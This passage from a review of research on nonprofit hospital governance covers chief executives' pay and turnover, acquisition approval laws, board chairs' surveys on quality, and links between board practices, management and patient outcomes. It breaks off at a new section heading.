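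Hospitals with a profit margin ten percentage points higher tended to pay their chief executives about 6 per cent more, or about $34,000 on the post-2008 average of $600,000. Rural hospitals were an exception, with almost no link between pay and profit.

Quality had no significant link to chief executives' pay, and the estimate is fairly precise. The coefficient on the quality index was −0.026, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.059 to 0.007. Nonprofit hospitals typically differ by half a point on this index, and an improvement of that size would be associated with anything from pay about 3 per cent lower to pay less than half a per cent higher. The test could miss rewards for recent improvements, because each year's published death and readmission rates cover the previous 36 months, so a sudden improvement takes three years to show in full. A board using more recent internal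 figures could have rewarded its chief executive before then.

Departures were measured by whether a given year was the chief executive's last. In the least profitable fifth of hospitals, 15.4 per cent of chief executives left in a year, against 10.8 per cent in the most profitable fifth. Departures had no reliable link with deaths or readmissions, but they were more likely when more patients said they would not recommend the hospital. When that share rose by one standard deviation, the chance of a departure rose by about two percentage points, from an average of 12 per cent. In the same regression, it rose by only about one point when the profit margin fell by one standard deviation.

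Lewellen and colleagues discuss this exception only in their appendix. Their main text says that the results for turnover resemble those for pay, which understates the exception. On these numbers, unhappy patients are at least as bad for a chief executive's prospects as a poor financial year. However, the data do not distinguish dismissals from retirements, and turmoil at a hospital may cause both patient dissatisfaction and the chief executive's departure.

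Directors' positions were fairly secure. Director turnover averaged 13 per cent a year and was only one percentage point higher in the least profitable fifth of hospitals than in the most profitable fifth.

Eldenburg, Hermalin and colleagues (2001) studied California hospitals in *Hospital Governance, Performance Objectives, and Organizational Form*. They found higher turnover of chief executives where hospitals provided a lot of uncompensated care, and higher turnover of board members where hospitals provided little of it. Both patterns varied in strength among nonprofit, for-profit and government hospitals, which Eldenburg and colleagues take as a sign that the boards of these three types pursue different aims.

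Lewellen and colleagues tested chief executives' pay and departures only at nonprofits, because for-profit hospitals generally do not disclose what their chief executives earn. Their finding that nonprofit boards do not pay for quality therefore does not show whether for-profit boards do. For-profit chief executives' rewards are tied much more closely to financial performance. The median chief executive of a listed system held shares and options worth $27.2 million, and would have gained about $218,000 from a 1 per cent rise in the company's value.

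### Where the studies of pay disagree

Other researchers agree that size matters most to chief executives' pay. Jenkins, Short and Ho (2024), in *The determinants of nonprofit hospital CEO compensation*, studied 1,113 nonprofit systems and independent hospitals in 2012 and 868 in 2019. In 2019, chief executives of organisations with 500 or more beds earned about 5.5 times as much as those with fewer than 100, after controls for profit, teaching and charity care, up from about 4.2 times in 2012. They report the 2019 gap as 170 per cent, but that figure is a difference in logarithms multiplied by 100, which understates a gap this large. Each additional $1 million of profit was associated with about 0.05 per cent more pay in 2019, and charity care had no significant link with pay in either year.

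The studies also mostly agree on clinical results. Joynt and colleagues (2014) found no significant link between pay and deaths or readmissions within 30 days. In *What do nonprofit hospitals reward?*, Mulligan, Choksy and colleagues (2022) describe that study as the first to test for such a link. They found no significant link either when they compared 2010 with 2015, but their estimate is imprecise. A death rate one percentage point lower was associated with nearly 6 per cent more pay, with a margin of error running from 13 per cent more pay to 2 per cent less.

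The partial exception is the follow-up by Jenkins, Short and Ho, *Nonprofit Hospital CEO Compensation* (2025), which measured quality by deaths among pneumonia patients and hospital-wide readmissions. Better quality was more strongly associated with higher pay in 2012 than in 2019. They conclude that hospitals were increasingly rewarding chief executives for running a large organization rather than for running it well.

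Researchers disagree on whether chief executives are paid more when patients are more satisfied. Jenkins and colleagues summarise earlier research, including Joynt's, as linking satisfied patients to higher pay. Mulligan and colleagues found that each additional percentage point of patients who would recommend the hospital was associated with about 1 per cent more pay, but the result was significant only at the 10 per cent level and disappeared when they looked only at hospitals that had kept the same chief executive. Lewellen and colleagues, who had 9,704 yearly observations to Mulligan and colleagues' 882, found no link. The 2025 study did not include satisfaction.

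Differences in method probably explain some of this. Joynt and colleagues compared different hospitals at one point in time, and a hospital in a wealthy suburb may have both satisfied patients and a well-paid chief executive without either causing the other. Mulligan and colleagues and Lewellen and colleagues compared each hospital with itself, which removes that problem. They also used the same survey differently, with one team counting patients who would recommend the hospital and the other counting those who would not.

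Boards may respond to patients' opinions mainly by replacing the chief executive and seldom by changing a sitting chief executive's pay. That would explain why Lewellen and colleagues find a link between patients' opinions and departures, and why the link Mulligan and colleagues find with pay disappears when the chief executive stays. This is a guess, and Mulligan and colleagues' subsample of hospitals with the same chief executive is small. The next section covers surveys in which boards describe how they judge their chief executives.

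### The case for weak incentives

A hospital board may have good reason not to tie pay to quality. Lewellen and colleagues cite a 1991 paper in which the economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom showed why a sensible employer might avoid paying for results when only some parts of a job can be measured.

In a simple version of their model, a chief executive spends *f* hours on the hospital's finances and *q* hours on the quality of care. The board can measure financial results but not quality, so it offers a salary plus a bonus of *b* for each hour's worth of financial results. Her work is equally tiring however she divides her hours between the two tasks, and she likes it enough to put in *T* hours for the salary alone.

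With no bonus, she works *T* hours and has no reason to favour either task, so the board can ask for whatever division of those hours suits the patients and she will agree. With any bonus above zero, each hour that she moves from quality to finances earns her *b* without adding to her work, so she moves all of them and *q* falls to zero. If the hospital needs both tasks done, a flat salary is better than any bonus.

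Real chief executives care about patients and would not go that far, but the pull is in the same direction.

The pay of nonprofit chief executives partly fits this argument, because their financial incentives are weak. Lewellen and colleagues estimate that one more percentage point of margin adds about $21,000 to the pay of a typical nonprofit system's chief executive, who earns $3.5 million. But a flat salary is best under the model, and nonprofit boards instead pay a little for profit and nothing for quality, which is a mild form of the contract that Holmstrom and Milgrom warn against.

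Quality is also easier to measure than the model assumes, because Medicare publishes death and readmission rates. But a bonus tied to those rates would reward a hospital for recording patients as sicker than they were, as well as for saving them.

Flat pay does not reward the chief executive for good care, so directors have to monitor care themselves. Lewellen and colleagues doubt that large, unpaid boards are well placed to do this. The multitask argument is therefore a decent defence of how nonprofit boards pay chief executives, but it makes any weakness in the boards' monitoring more serious.

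### Takeovers and state approval

In the year a hospital system acquired a nonprofit hospital and the two years after, the chance that the hospital's chief executive would leave was about ten percentage points above the usual 12 per cent. Directors also left faster. Chief executives who kept their jobs got no significant rise in pay.

Such acquisitions are rarer among nonprofits. In an average year, systems acquired 4.8 per cent of for-profit hospitals and 2.4 per cent of nonprofit ones. After controlling for size, growth, location and similar factors, Lewellen and colleagues found a gap of 2.0 to 2.2 percentage points. The gap was wider among hospitals that were doing badly, growing by another 1.2 percentage points when margins fell by ten points.

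State law explains much of this. Many states require the attorney general, a court or a state agency to approve the acquisition of a nonprofit hospital. Lewellen and colleagues scored each state's law from 0 to 2, with one point for each approval the law strictly requires and half-points for weaker provisions. They compared the gap between nonprofit and for-profit hospitals across states. The for-profit hospitals serve as a control group because anything that makes all hospital takeovers rare in a state, such as a weak economy, should affect them too.

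The gap was 1.1 percentage points in states that required no approval and 3.7 points in states with a score of 1, a difference of 2.6 points. The average hospital was in a state with a score of 0.65, so approval rules would account for about 1.7 points of its gap (0.65 × 2.6) and everything else for 1.1. This fits Lewellen and colleagues' statement that oversight explains more than half of the gap. Laws that required only advance notice had no detectable effect.

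States with strict laws could still differ from others in ways that affect nonprofits in particular. To check, Lewellen and colleagues compared hospitals under different laws within the same regional hospital market, 97 of which cross a state border. The estimated effect of one point on the scale rose from 2.6 to 4.0 percentage points, which makes local economic conditions an unlikely explanation.

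State approval rules for acquisitions seem to deter buyers in general rather than stop bad deals. They reduced acquisitions of financially weak nonprofits as much as those of strong ones, and nonprofits with poor margins were more likely to close in states that required approval. Attorneys general, who fill the role in a charity that shareholders fill in a company, thus help shield its managers from another source of pressure, the threat of acquisition.

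The weaker takeover market for nonprofit hospitals may do little harm to patients' safety, because quality did not reliably predict takeovers of for-profit hospitals either. Buyers responded to hospitals' finances and, among for-profit hospitals only, to charity care. The fifth of for-profit hospitals that provided the most charity care were the most likely to be taken over, and charity care at for-profit targets fell abruptly after takeover. A more active takeover market would probably have made nonprofit managers more careful with their hospitals' finances, but nothing in these data suggests that it would have improved patients' safety.

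### Better care under weaker governance

Nonprofit hospitals score 0.08 on the quality index, against −0.29 for for-profits. The index combines Medicare's risk-adjusted death rates, its readmission rates, and the share of surveyed patients who would not recommend the hospital. Lewellen and colleagues rescaled each measure every year to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, reversed the sign so that higher is better, and averaged the three.

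| Part of the index | Nonprofit | For-profit | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low deaths | 0.04 | −0.03 | 0.07 |
| Low readmissions | 0.07 | −0.19 | 0.25 |
| Few patients who would not recommend | 0.14 | −0.70 | 0.85 |

About 72 per cent of the nonprofits' lead comes from patients' opinions and only 6 per cent from deaths. In Mulligan and colleagues' sample of nonprofit hospitals, the standard deviation of a similar death rate was about 0.8 percentage points. If the same holds here, the difference in deaths is roughly one patient in 1,800. It is fair to conclude that patients like nonprofit hospitals better and return to hospital somewhat less often, but the claim that nonprofits save more lives has much weaker support.

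Tracking the same hospitals through a change of status gives a cleaner comparison than these raw averages. When nonprofits became for-profit, their score on the index fell by about 0.13, a third of the raw gap. That supports the view that the profit motive harms quality. But hospitals that became nonprofit did not improve; their score fell by 0.07, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from no change. Part of the decline after nonprofits became for-profit may therefore come from the disruption of a takeover and not from the new owner's motives.

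Nonprofits could provide somewhat better care even with weak governance, because "strong" governance in this literature means that how managers fare depends closely on how well they meet the organisation's goals. At a for-profit hospital the goal is profit. If cutting nurses raises profit and patients cannot tell, a small, expert, well-paid board with a large stake will tend to make sure the cuts happen. A nonprofit's looser control lets managers waste money, but it also leaves doctors and nurses freer to work to their own standards. Lewellen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, in which weaker control may be worth accepting to avoid the distortions of the profit motive.

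It is also unclear how weak the boards are at overseeing care. Lewellen and colleagues judge them by features that researchers who study company boards consider desirable, but do not test whether nonprofit hospitals with smaller boards, or with more outsiders who know hospitals, have fewer deaths.

The good average is only limited reassurance, because each hospital has its own board, and a board's failure matters most when something goes badly wrong at one hospital. The death and readmission rates cover three conditions that mostly affect older people, so a hospital could do well on them and still have a dangerous surgical or maternity unit.

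### When the chief executive is a director

*Non-Profit Hospital Governance, Conduct, and CEO Pay*, by Kessler and Wygal, comes closer to testing whether a feature of the board affects care. It covers 1,744 nonprofit hospitals from 2018 to 2022 and compares those whose chief executive sits on the board with the rest.

Theory offers arguments both for and against giving the chief executive a seat on the board. Fama and Jensen's principle of separating management from control counts against it. But the chief executive knows things that the other directors do not, and a single clear line of command may help an organisation that has several goals.

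Kessler and Wygal combined two American Hospital Association surveys with tax returns, Medicare records and data on the prices private insurers pay. They compared hospitals within the same county and controlled for board size and other characteristics. Hospitals whose chief executive was a board member charged higher prices, had higher operating margins and paid the chief executive more. They also served fewer low-income patients and had better quality, though both links were weaker.

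The first group of results is consistent with the chief executive's seat weakening the board. An earlier study by Brickley, Van Horn and Wedig, of 308 nonprofit hospitals between 1998 and 2002, likewise found higher pay where insiders sat on the board. The finding of better care does not fit this explanation. If the seat only helped chief executives serve themselves, we would not expect care to be better, especially as boards appear to pay them nothing for improving it.

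Kessler and Wygal judge that the costs to society probably exceed the benefit from better quality, but they advise caution because the links may not be causal. That caution is justified, because a chief executive who has made a hospital rich and well regarded may get a board seat as a result. Higher prices could also pay for better care, in which case the board seat may have little to do with quality.

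A chief executive can attend meetings and report to the board without having a vote. Comparing chief executives with and without a formal seat therefore cannot show whether directors make better decisions about safety when the person who knows most is in the room. It also cannot show how much directors learned from either group, or whether they could check what they heard.

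## The 2010 survey of American hospital board chairs

In *Hospital governance and the quality of care*, Ashish Jha and Arnold Epstein (2010) asked hospital board chairs what their boards discussed and how good they thought their hospital's care was. Tax returns list a hospital's directors and its chief executive's pay, but don't include this information. Jha and Epstein compared the answers from hospitals with good and poor records on quality. The two groups differed widely in what their boards did, but much less in how good the chairs believed their own hospital to be.

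### What the chairs answered

Jha and Epstein started with 3,410 nonprofit hospitals that had 2007 scores from the Hospital Quality Alliance, a national programme for reporting on care. The scores were process measures covering 19 recommended steps for patients with heart attacks, heart failure or pneumonia. According to HealthLeaders Media's *Half of Nonprofit Hospital Boards Don't Value Clinical Quality as Top Concern* (2009), the top tenth of hospitals counted as high performers and the bottom tenth as low performers. The researchers randomly sampled 1,000 hospitals but oversampled high and low performers, because a simple random sample would have included only about 100 of each.

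*Governing for Quality in a 'No-Outcome, No-Income' World* (2010), an article in *Trustee*, a magazine for hospital directors, gives the number of chairs as 922. Some of them headed more than one hospital. Between November 2007 and January 2008, 722 chairs (78 per cent) replied, a high rate for a survey of busy volunteers.

Each chair picked the board's two highest priorities from a list of six: quality, financial performance, operations, business strategy, patient satisfaction and community benefit. Fewer than half picked quality. Quality was on the agenda of every board meeting at 63 per cent of hospitals, compared with 93 per cent for finance. Only 42 per cent of boards spent at least a fifth of their time on clinical quality. Fifty-nine per cent of hospitals had a quality committee, and 32 per cent of boards received formal training in quality.

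Boards were readier to approve goals than to follow them up. *The role of hospital managers in quality and patient safety*, a review of 19 studies by Parand, Dopson and colleagues (2014), reports that 91 per cent of the boards had set or endorsed a goal for patient satisfaction, 83 per cent for medication errors and 82 per cent for infections caught in hospital. Following up a goal takes time at every later meeting, and far fewer boards set that time aside.

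*Quality of care low on hospital boards' priority list* (O'Reilly, 2009) reports that 44 per cent of chairs put quality among the top two criteria for judging the chief executive. Even this figure may overstate the weight boards give to quality, since the pay studies in the previous section found no consistent link between clinical results and chief executives' pay.

| Chairs' answers | All hospitals | Low performers | High performers |
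| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality is a top-two criterion for judging the chief executive | 44% | 30% | 60% |
| The board regularly reviews a quality dashboard | 72% | 62% | 91% |
| The board has moderate or substantial expertise in quality | nearly 75% | 66% | 87% |

A dashboard here is a short, regular report of the main quality figures. The absence of a dashboard is stronger evidence about a hospital's performance than its presence. In a group with equal numbers of high and low performers, about 59 per cent of the hospitals whose boards review a dashboard would be high performers (91 ÷ 153), which is only slightly better than even, compared with about 19 per cent of those whose boards do not (9 ÷ 47).

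Boards of high-performing hospitals were also more likely to have a quality committee, discuss quality at every meeting and spend a fifth of their time on it. Yet only 20 per cent of all chairs named the chair, the board or one of its committees among the two strongest influences on quality at their hospital. Chairs at high-performing hospitals were nearly four times as likely to do so as chairs at low-performing ones.

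### Chairs who overrated their own hospital

Jha and Epstein asked the chairs to compare their hospital with the typical American one. *Trustee* reports that 58 per cent of respondents from low-performing hospitals, those in the bottom tenth of the country on the survey's own measure, called theirs better or much better.

A lack of figures cannot fully explain why chairs of low-performing hospitals overrated them. If 62 per cent of low performers had boards that regularly reviewed a dashboard and 58 per cent had chairs who overrated the hospital, at least 20 per cent had both. Chairs can easily overrate a hospital if its dashboard compares it only with its own past. A hospital that raises the share of patients getting a recommended step from 70 to 75 per cent will see steady progress on its chart, even if the typical hospital has reached 90.

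James Reinertsen, a consultant and former hospital chief executive, gave O'Reilly a simpler explanation. He said boards tend to assume that care is already fairly good and look for leaders who can handle finance, strategy and growth: "They take the core business of delivering care kind of for granted." It is sensible for a board that believes this to focus on finance, so telling it to care more about quality may do little until someone corrects the belief.

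The first national survey of English hospital chairs, to which 132 of 171 replied, let Jha test indirectly whether chairs with more time and knowledge judge better. English chairs are paid and spend up to three days a week on the work, while most American chairs are volunteers, often with another full-time job. In England, 72 per cent of chairs named patient safety or clinical effectiveness as the top priority for oversight, compared with 31 per cent in the United States. According to FierceHealthcare's *Hospital boards need more focus on quality of care*, quality was on every agenda at 98 per cent of English hospitals and 68 per cent of American ones, though reports of the original survey give the American figure as 63 per cent. Becker's Hospital Review's *US Hospital Boards Less Engaged in Quality Than English Counterparts* reports that nearly a third of English chairs said their boards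 had substantial expertise in quality, compared with 19 per cent of American chairs.

Despite their extra time and expertise, the English chairs greatly overestimated their hospitals' quality, much as the Americans had.

In *The role of boards in clinical governance*, Bismark, Walter and Studdert (2013) adapted the American questionnaire for the Australian state of Victoria and sent it to four members of each of the state's 85 public health service boards. Of the 231 members who answered the question about overall quality, 225 rated their own service the same as or better than the typical Victorian one, six did not know, and none rated it worse.

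In *What information should a hospital board receive about hospital quality?*, Duckett calls this a "mathematical impossibility". That is slightly too strong, because many services could cluster around the middle and honestly describe themselves as typical. But the services ranged from city hospitals with more than 500 beds to rural ones with fewer than five, and it is very hard to believe that none was worse than typical. Fewer than 1 per cent of members rated their service as worse even on particular aspects, such as having a safe and skilled workforce, so they were not merely choosing a flattering meaning for the broad phrase "overall quality".

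Every Victorian board had to have a quality committee, so having one does not prevent overestimation either. Bismark and colleagues attribute the problem partly to a lack of comparisons. Half the boards did not measure their service against outside figures, and the state health department made few outcome measures available for doing so. Duckett blames the information that managers give their boards, and proposed about 70 additional indicators for board reports. These may help fill the gaps, but Bismark and colleagues also report that board members complained of having too much data and too little meaningful information. A few prominent comparisons with other hospitals might well do more to correct a false belief than dozens of indicators.

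### Which practices went with fewer deaths

Process scores do not measure whether patients survive. For 490 hospitals, Jiang, Lockee and colleagues (2009), in *Board oversight of quality*, matched presidents' and chief executives' answers to an earlier survey with 20 process measures in four clinical areas and with risk-adjusted death rates. In the table, the process score is the average share of patients who received the recommended steps.

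| Board practice | Process score: with / without | Deaths: with / without | Significant link? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has a quality committee | 83.8% / 80.2% | 6.2% / 7.9% | Yes |
| Sets strategic goals for quality | 82.8% / 80.3% | 6.6% / 7.9% | Yes |
| Helps to set the hospital's quality agenda | 83.2% / 80.9% | 6.4% / 7.7% | Yes |
| Has a quality item in board meetings | 83.2% / 78.5% | 6.5% / 8.6% | Yes |
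| Judges senior executives partly on quality and safety | 83.1% / 80.4% | 6.6% / 7.6% | Yes |
| Hears of corrective action after adverse events | 82.5% / 81.8% | 7.0% / 6.6% | No |
| Takes part in physician credentialing | 82.8% / 81.5% | 6.9% / 6.9% | No |
| Gives new members an orientation on quality | 82.9% / 81.7% | 6.8% / 7.0% | No |
| Educates members on quality | 82.8% / 81.9% | 7.0% / 6.9% | No |

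A sixth practice, using a dashboard with national benchmarks, was also significantly linked to both better process scores and fewer deaths. *Several practices of hospital governing boards are linked to improved quality*, a summary from AHRQ, the federal health research agency where two of the researchers worked, adds that hospitals did even better when the chief medical officer sat on the quality committee.

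The practices without a link included credentialing, the vetting of doctors. In an interview study that Parand and colleagues review, hospital leaders largely agreed that this was the board's critical duty in quality. But Medicare's rules require boards to appoint the doctors, so boards that said they took no part were probably unusual or had read the question differently. Because nearly all boards do it, a survey can show little about its value.

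Reports of corrective action tell the board what the hospital did after a patient was injured. This seems like information a board should want, but hospitals whose boards received the reports had slightly more deaths, 7.0 per cent against 6.6. The difference was not significant and may be noise. If it is real, the most likely reason is that hospitals with more accidents have more to report. But if outcomes can affect what boards receive, the six encouraging results could also reflect the effect of outcomes on board practices, rather than the reverse.

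### Does the board's attention cause the better care?

Jha and Epstein said they could not "affirm a causal link". They also called boards a possible target for policymakers who want better hospitals, and Epstein told O'Reilly that getting executives to prioritise quality could be "a major lever". These approaches would work only if the link is causal, and there are several reasons to doubt that it is.

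Timing is one of them. The chairs described their boards from November 2007 to January 2008, but the scores came from 2007, so the care was given before the survey or, at best, during it. A hospital with good scores may put them on every agenda because directors enjoy good news. Bad scores could also frighten a board into forming a committee. Some poor hospitals would then have committees because their boards were paying attention, which could conceal a benefit. A single survey cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

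HealthLeaders Media raised another possibility, that good chief executives produce both good care and attentive boards. An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose that 100 hospitals have strong chief executives and a death rate of 6 per cent, and 100 have weak ones and a death rate of 8 per cent. Strong chief executives persuade 80 of their boards to form a quality committee, and weak ones only 40. The committees themselves do nothing at all. The average death rate in hospitals with a committee is then

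(80 × 6% + 40 × 8%) ÷ 120 = 6.7%

and in hospitals without one it is

(20 × 6% + 60 × 8%) ÷ 80 = 7.5%.

A useless committee would seem to prevent eight deaths in every 1,000 patients.

In the example, strong and weak chief executives differ by two points, but the gap between hospitals with and without a committee is only 0.8, because some strong chief executives have no committee and some weak ones have one. A hidden cause of this kind must always have a larger effect than the gap it creates. To produce all of Jiang and colleagues' 1.7 points, strong and weak chief executives in the example would have to differ by about four points. More plausibly, the two groups of hospitals differ in several ways at once, such as size, money and staffing. Bismark and colleagues found some direct support for this in Victoria, where boards of larger services carried out more of the 15 quality activities on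 the questionnaire.

*Governance Around Quality of Care at Hospitals that Disproportionately Care for Black Patients* (Jha and Epstein, 2011) compared the priorities and practices of boards at those hospitals with those of boards elsewhere. The comparison is relevant to whether boards affect quality of care, because a hospital's location and income could influence both whom it can recruit to its board and how many nurses it can afford. The quality of the board and the quality of care could then be correlated even if neither affected the other.

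The gap in deaths is also so large that it is better explained by differences between the hospitals than by anything a committee does. If committees caused the whole difference between 7.9 and 6.2 per cent, they would be preventing more than a fifth of deaths. Yet hospitals with committees gave recommended steps only 3.6 percentage points more often. If each patient was due five such steps, a hundred patients would receive 18 more steps in the hospitals with committees, and 1.7 fewer of them would die, so about one extra step in eleven would have to save a life. Ordinary steps such as giving aspirin on arrival do not work nearly that well. Committees might save lives in ways that the process measures miss, for example by reducing infections. But researchers have had mixed results when they looked for lower death rates at hospitals with better process scores.

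The survey also relies on self-report, a weakness that people sometimes overstate. Chairs can give only rough estimates of how they spend their time. In one study of 30 hospitals in Parand and colleagues' review, chief executives said 35 per cent of board meeting time went to quality, while chairs of the same group of hospitals said 27 per cent. Random errors of this kind would make the link between board attention and hospital performance look weaker than it is. Errors that depend on results are more serious. A chair who has just seen excellent scores may well remember the board as more attentive than it was, which would make a link appear where none exists.

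Jiang and colleagues surveyed chief executives about their own boards. The chief executives' answers about meeting time were close to those of the chairs in Jha and Epstein's survey, although chief executives might seem a worse source. In a related 2008 study by Jiang and colleagues, 41 per cent of chief executives said that the board spent more than a fifth of its meeting time on quality, compared with 42 per cent of chairs. Chief executives reported dashboards more often, at 86 per cent compared with 72 per cent of chairs.

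Jiang and colleagues tested ten practices against two outcomes, making 20 comparisons. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about one of these should look significant by luck. They found six practices with significant links to both outcomes, which luck alone would almost never produce. A bigger problem is that the six practices are not independent. A board with a quality committee is also likely to have goals, a dashboard and an agenda item, so all six links may reflect one well-organised type of hospital. A board therefore cannot tell from the survey which practice to adopt first. A follow-up, *Enhancing board oversight on quality of hospital care* (2012), looked for the dimensions underlying such practices at 445 hospitals. ECRI's *Study Examines Hospital Governing Board Practices That Improve Quality of Care* (2012) reports that most of them centred on making the board, managers and doctors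 more accountable, and that its results again favoured a quality committee.

The English survey is a partial check on whether a board's attention to quality improves care. If it does, the link between the two should also appear in England, where it was generally weaker. Attention may do little, and in America may mainly be a sign of hospitals that are well run for other reasons. When a health service expects every board to discuss quality, those discussions no longer distinguish the well-run hospitals. But the survey may also have missed a real effect, because it had only 132 replies and 98 per cent of boards had quality on every agenda, which left very few others for comparison. Either way, the result gives little support to the recommendation, which FierceHealthcare quotes from the English study, that American policymakers consider requiring boards to take more responsibility for quality.

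The whole field has these weaknesses. Parand and colleagues found that 18 of their 19 studies covered a single point in time, and that only one of the quantitative studies reported adequate control for other differences between hospitals. Millar, Mannion and colleagues reviewed 122 papers in *Hospital Board Oversight of Quality and Patient Safety* (2013), found mostly American surveys of the same type and described the field as "relatively inchoate". They still thought some guidance had empirical support, including the advice to set clear and measurable goals. A quality committee costs little, so a board need not wait for proof that it works before forming one, but it would be a mistake to treat the committee's existence as evidence that patients are safe.

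### What a better study would look like

Repeated surveys of the same hospitals would deal with some of these problems. Researchers could record when each board formed a committee and follow deaths for several years before and after. Comparing each hospital with itself, as some of the pay studies did, would show whether deaths had begun to fall before the committee existed. It would not remove the effect of a new chief executive who reorganises the board and the wards in the same year, so researchers would also need to look separately at boards that formed a committee without a change of chief executive.

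The next section covers Tsai, Jha and colleagues (2015), who studied managers as well as boards in *Hospital Board and Management Practices are Strongly Related to Hospital Performance*.

A randomised trial would provide stronger evidence. Researchers would recruit hospitals without a quality committee, help a randomly chosen half to set one up and ask the rest to wait two or three years. Strong chief executives would then be about equally common in both groups. The researchers should choose one main outcome in advance, preferably risk-adjusted deaths, and have observers attend meetings so that the results don't depend on the chair's memory.

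The number of hospitals needed in each half is roughly

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² ÷ *d*²

where *s* is how much death rates vary between hospitals (the standard deviation) and *d* is the difference the trial should be able to detect. The constants correspond to an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent threshold. In Mulligan and colleagues' sample of nonprofit hospitals, *s* was about 0.8 percentage points for a death rate of this general kind. If a committee really cut deaths by 1.7 points, four hospitals in each half would be enough. A more believable effect of 0.2 points would need about 250 in each half. The calculation is crude, and using each hospital's earlier death rate would reduce the numbers, but it suggests why nobody should expect a quick answer.

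Overestimation would be much easier to study. Researchers could bypass hospital managers and send a random half of boards a one-page report each quarter with their hospital's national rank on a few outcome measures. After a year, they could ask all the chairs how their hospital compares with the typical one. If chairs whose boards received the reports still overrated their hospitals, missing information would not be the main problem.

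### Boards' attention since 2024

The most recent large survey suggests that nearly all boards now look at quality figures. The American Hospital Association's *AHA National Governance Report* (2026) surveyed the chief executives of 1,059 hospitals and health systems between August and December 2024. Clinical quality was among the main indicators for 91 per cent of boards, patient safety for 89 per cent and patient satisfaction for 88 per cent. Nearly half of health system boards said their members spent more time on board work than three years earlier.

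This is much higher than the 72 per cent of chairs who reported regular dashboard reviews in 2007 and 2008, but some of the increase probably comes from asking different people different questions. In Jiang and colleagues' 2008 study, chief executives had already reported dashboards at 86 per cent of hospitals. A board can also rely on an indicator without spending much time on it, and the association's summary gives no figures for time spent on quality or for how boards rate their own hospital. It is fair to conclude that more boards see quality figures than did in 2008, but there is no comparable evidence that they have become better at judging their hospital's performance.

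Training has probably advanced less. The association found that 81 per cent of organisations had a formal orientation for new board members, but The Governance Institute, in *Falling Behind* (2026), estimates that roughly 70 per cent of boards do not require continuing education. The institute assists hospital boards, so it has an interest in finding them under-trained. The 2009 study, in which two of the institute's own staff took part, found no significant link between better care and either orientation or education on quality.

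Boards also seem to assess themselves less than they used to. *Why Board Evaluations Matter More Than Ever for Hospitals and Health Systems*, from Spencer Stuart, a consultancy that advises on such evaluations, cites the association's finding that 51 per cent of hospitals and systems had fully assessed their boards in the previous three years, down from 57 per cent a decade before. The share that assessed individual members fell from about a third to 19 per cent.

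A meeting with the chief executive or other senior managers is the most common element of a new director's orientation, at 93 per cent in the American Hospital Association's *Creating Excellence in Hospital Oversight* (2026). Most directors therefore first hear about the hospital's care from the people whose work they have joined the board to judge.

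## Studies of how boards affect managers and staff

Directors do not treat patients, so they have to influence the quality of care through other people. The Incidental Economist's *Quality in the board room—not just the operating room—can save lives* (2015) describes how they can do this. The board can choose the chief executive, judge her by the quality of care, and ask for regular measurement against targets. Managers can then introduce protocols that get important information to the right person and make sure equipment is where staff need it. Ashish Jha, of the 2010 survey, argues in the article that even skilled people cannot do good work if what they need is not ready to use.

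The surveys in the previous section compared boards with process scores and death rates, without examining the managers and staff in between. Other researchers have studied them, and one team sat in on the meetings.

### Boards and front-line managers

In 2015, Tsai and colleagues combined surveys of hospital boards in the United States and England with scored interviews of managers who ran clinical services, some of whom were doctors or nurses. Boivin (2015) explains in *Active Hospital Boards Linked to Better Clinical Outcomes* that the researchers wanted managers senior enough to have an overview but close enough to daily work to affect care directly. The surveys covered boards' attention to quality, such as how often it was on the agenda, and their use of quality data, for instance in setting goals and judging the chief executive. Because the managers were interviewed separately, a chair's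 overly favorable answers about the board could not raise the managers' scores.

The interviews covered operations, monitoring, targets and human resources, and the researchers scored each practice from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The table condenses some of the examples Tsai supplied for *Examples of high and low scoring in management study*.

| Practice | Score of 1 | Score of 3 | Score of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
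| Treatment protocols | Few exist, and clinicians treat the same condition differently | Protocols exist, but staff seldom use them | All clinical staff use them, and someone checks regularly |
| Tracking performance | Ad hoc, or limited to government targets | Senior staff formally track the main indicators | Tracking is continuous, and all staff see the results |
| Discussing performance | Poor data, no clear agenda or next steps | Good data and a clear agenda, but no search for root causes | Meetings look for root causes and agree what happens next |
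| Missed targets | No consequences | Managers tolerate them for a time | Staff retrain or move to work that suits them better |

Morse reports in *Hospital boards that pay closer attention to quality run better hospitals* that the sample was 103 acute hospitals across the two countries, with an average management score of 2.85, close to the middle column. According to Relias Media, hospitals whose boards scored above the median averaged 2.98 for management, and the others averaged 2.70. That gap of 0.28 is equivalent to scoring one point higher on just over a quarter of the practices and the same on the rest.

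The researchers also found that a board score one standard deviation higher went with a management score 0.297 of a standard deviation higher. If scores follow a bell curve, a board one standard deviation above average scores better than about 84 in every 100 boards, but we would expect the managers at that hospital to score better than only about 62 in every 100. With a link of this size, about 60 per cent of hospitals with above-median boards would also have above-median managers, compared with 50 per cent if the two scores were unrelated.

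Together, the two results suggest that a board one standard deviation better went with a management score a little under 0.2 points higher, or roughly 3.0 instead of 2.85. If board scores follow a bell curve, the top half averages 1.6 standard deviations above the bottom half, which should produce a management gap of 1.6 × 0.297, or about 0.48 of a standard deviation. That gap was 0.28 points, so one standard deviation of management is about 0.6 points, and 0.297 of that is a little under 0.2. The link is modest, and most of the variation in management is unrelated to the board score.

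Tsai and colleagues also found that managers were better at monitoring quality where boards paid more attention to it, and better at setting targets and running operations where boards made better use of quality data. These associations could arise because boards influence managers or because managers influence boards. A board that asks for infection figures every month obliges someone to collect them, and a hospital that already collects good figures can put them on the board's agenda.

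The trade press was less careful than the researchers about claiming cause and effect. Relias Media wrote that the effect of leadership had been "proven and quantified". Morse wrote that boards had a "direct effect" on managers, but then noted that the direction of influence was still unknown. Tsai told Boivin that exactly how boards affect clinical performance was unclear.

Teaching status could also affect both the board and management, because a famous teaching hospital may find it easier to recruit good directors and good managers. A third of the hospitals with above-median management scores were teaching hospitals, compared with 14 per cent of the rest. Well-managed hospitals were also more likely to use quality in judging the chief executive: 62.7 per cent did so, compared with 41.7 per cent of the rest. With only about 50 hospitals in each half of the sample, that gap of 21 percentage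 points has a margin of error of roughly 19 points either way.

### From managers to patients

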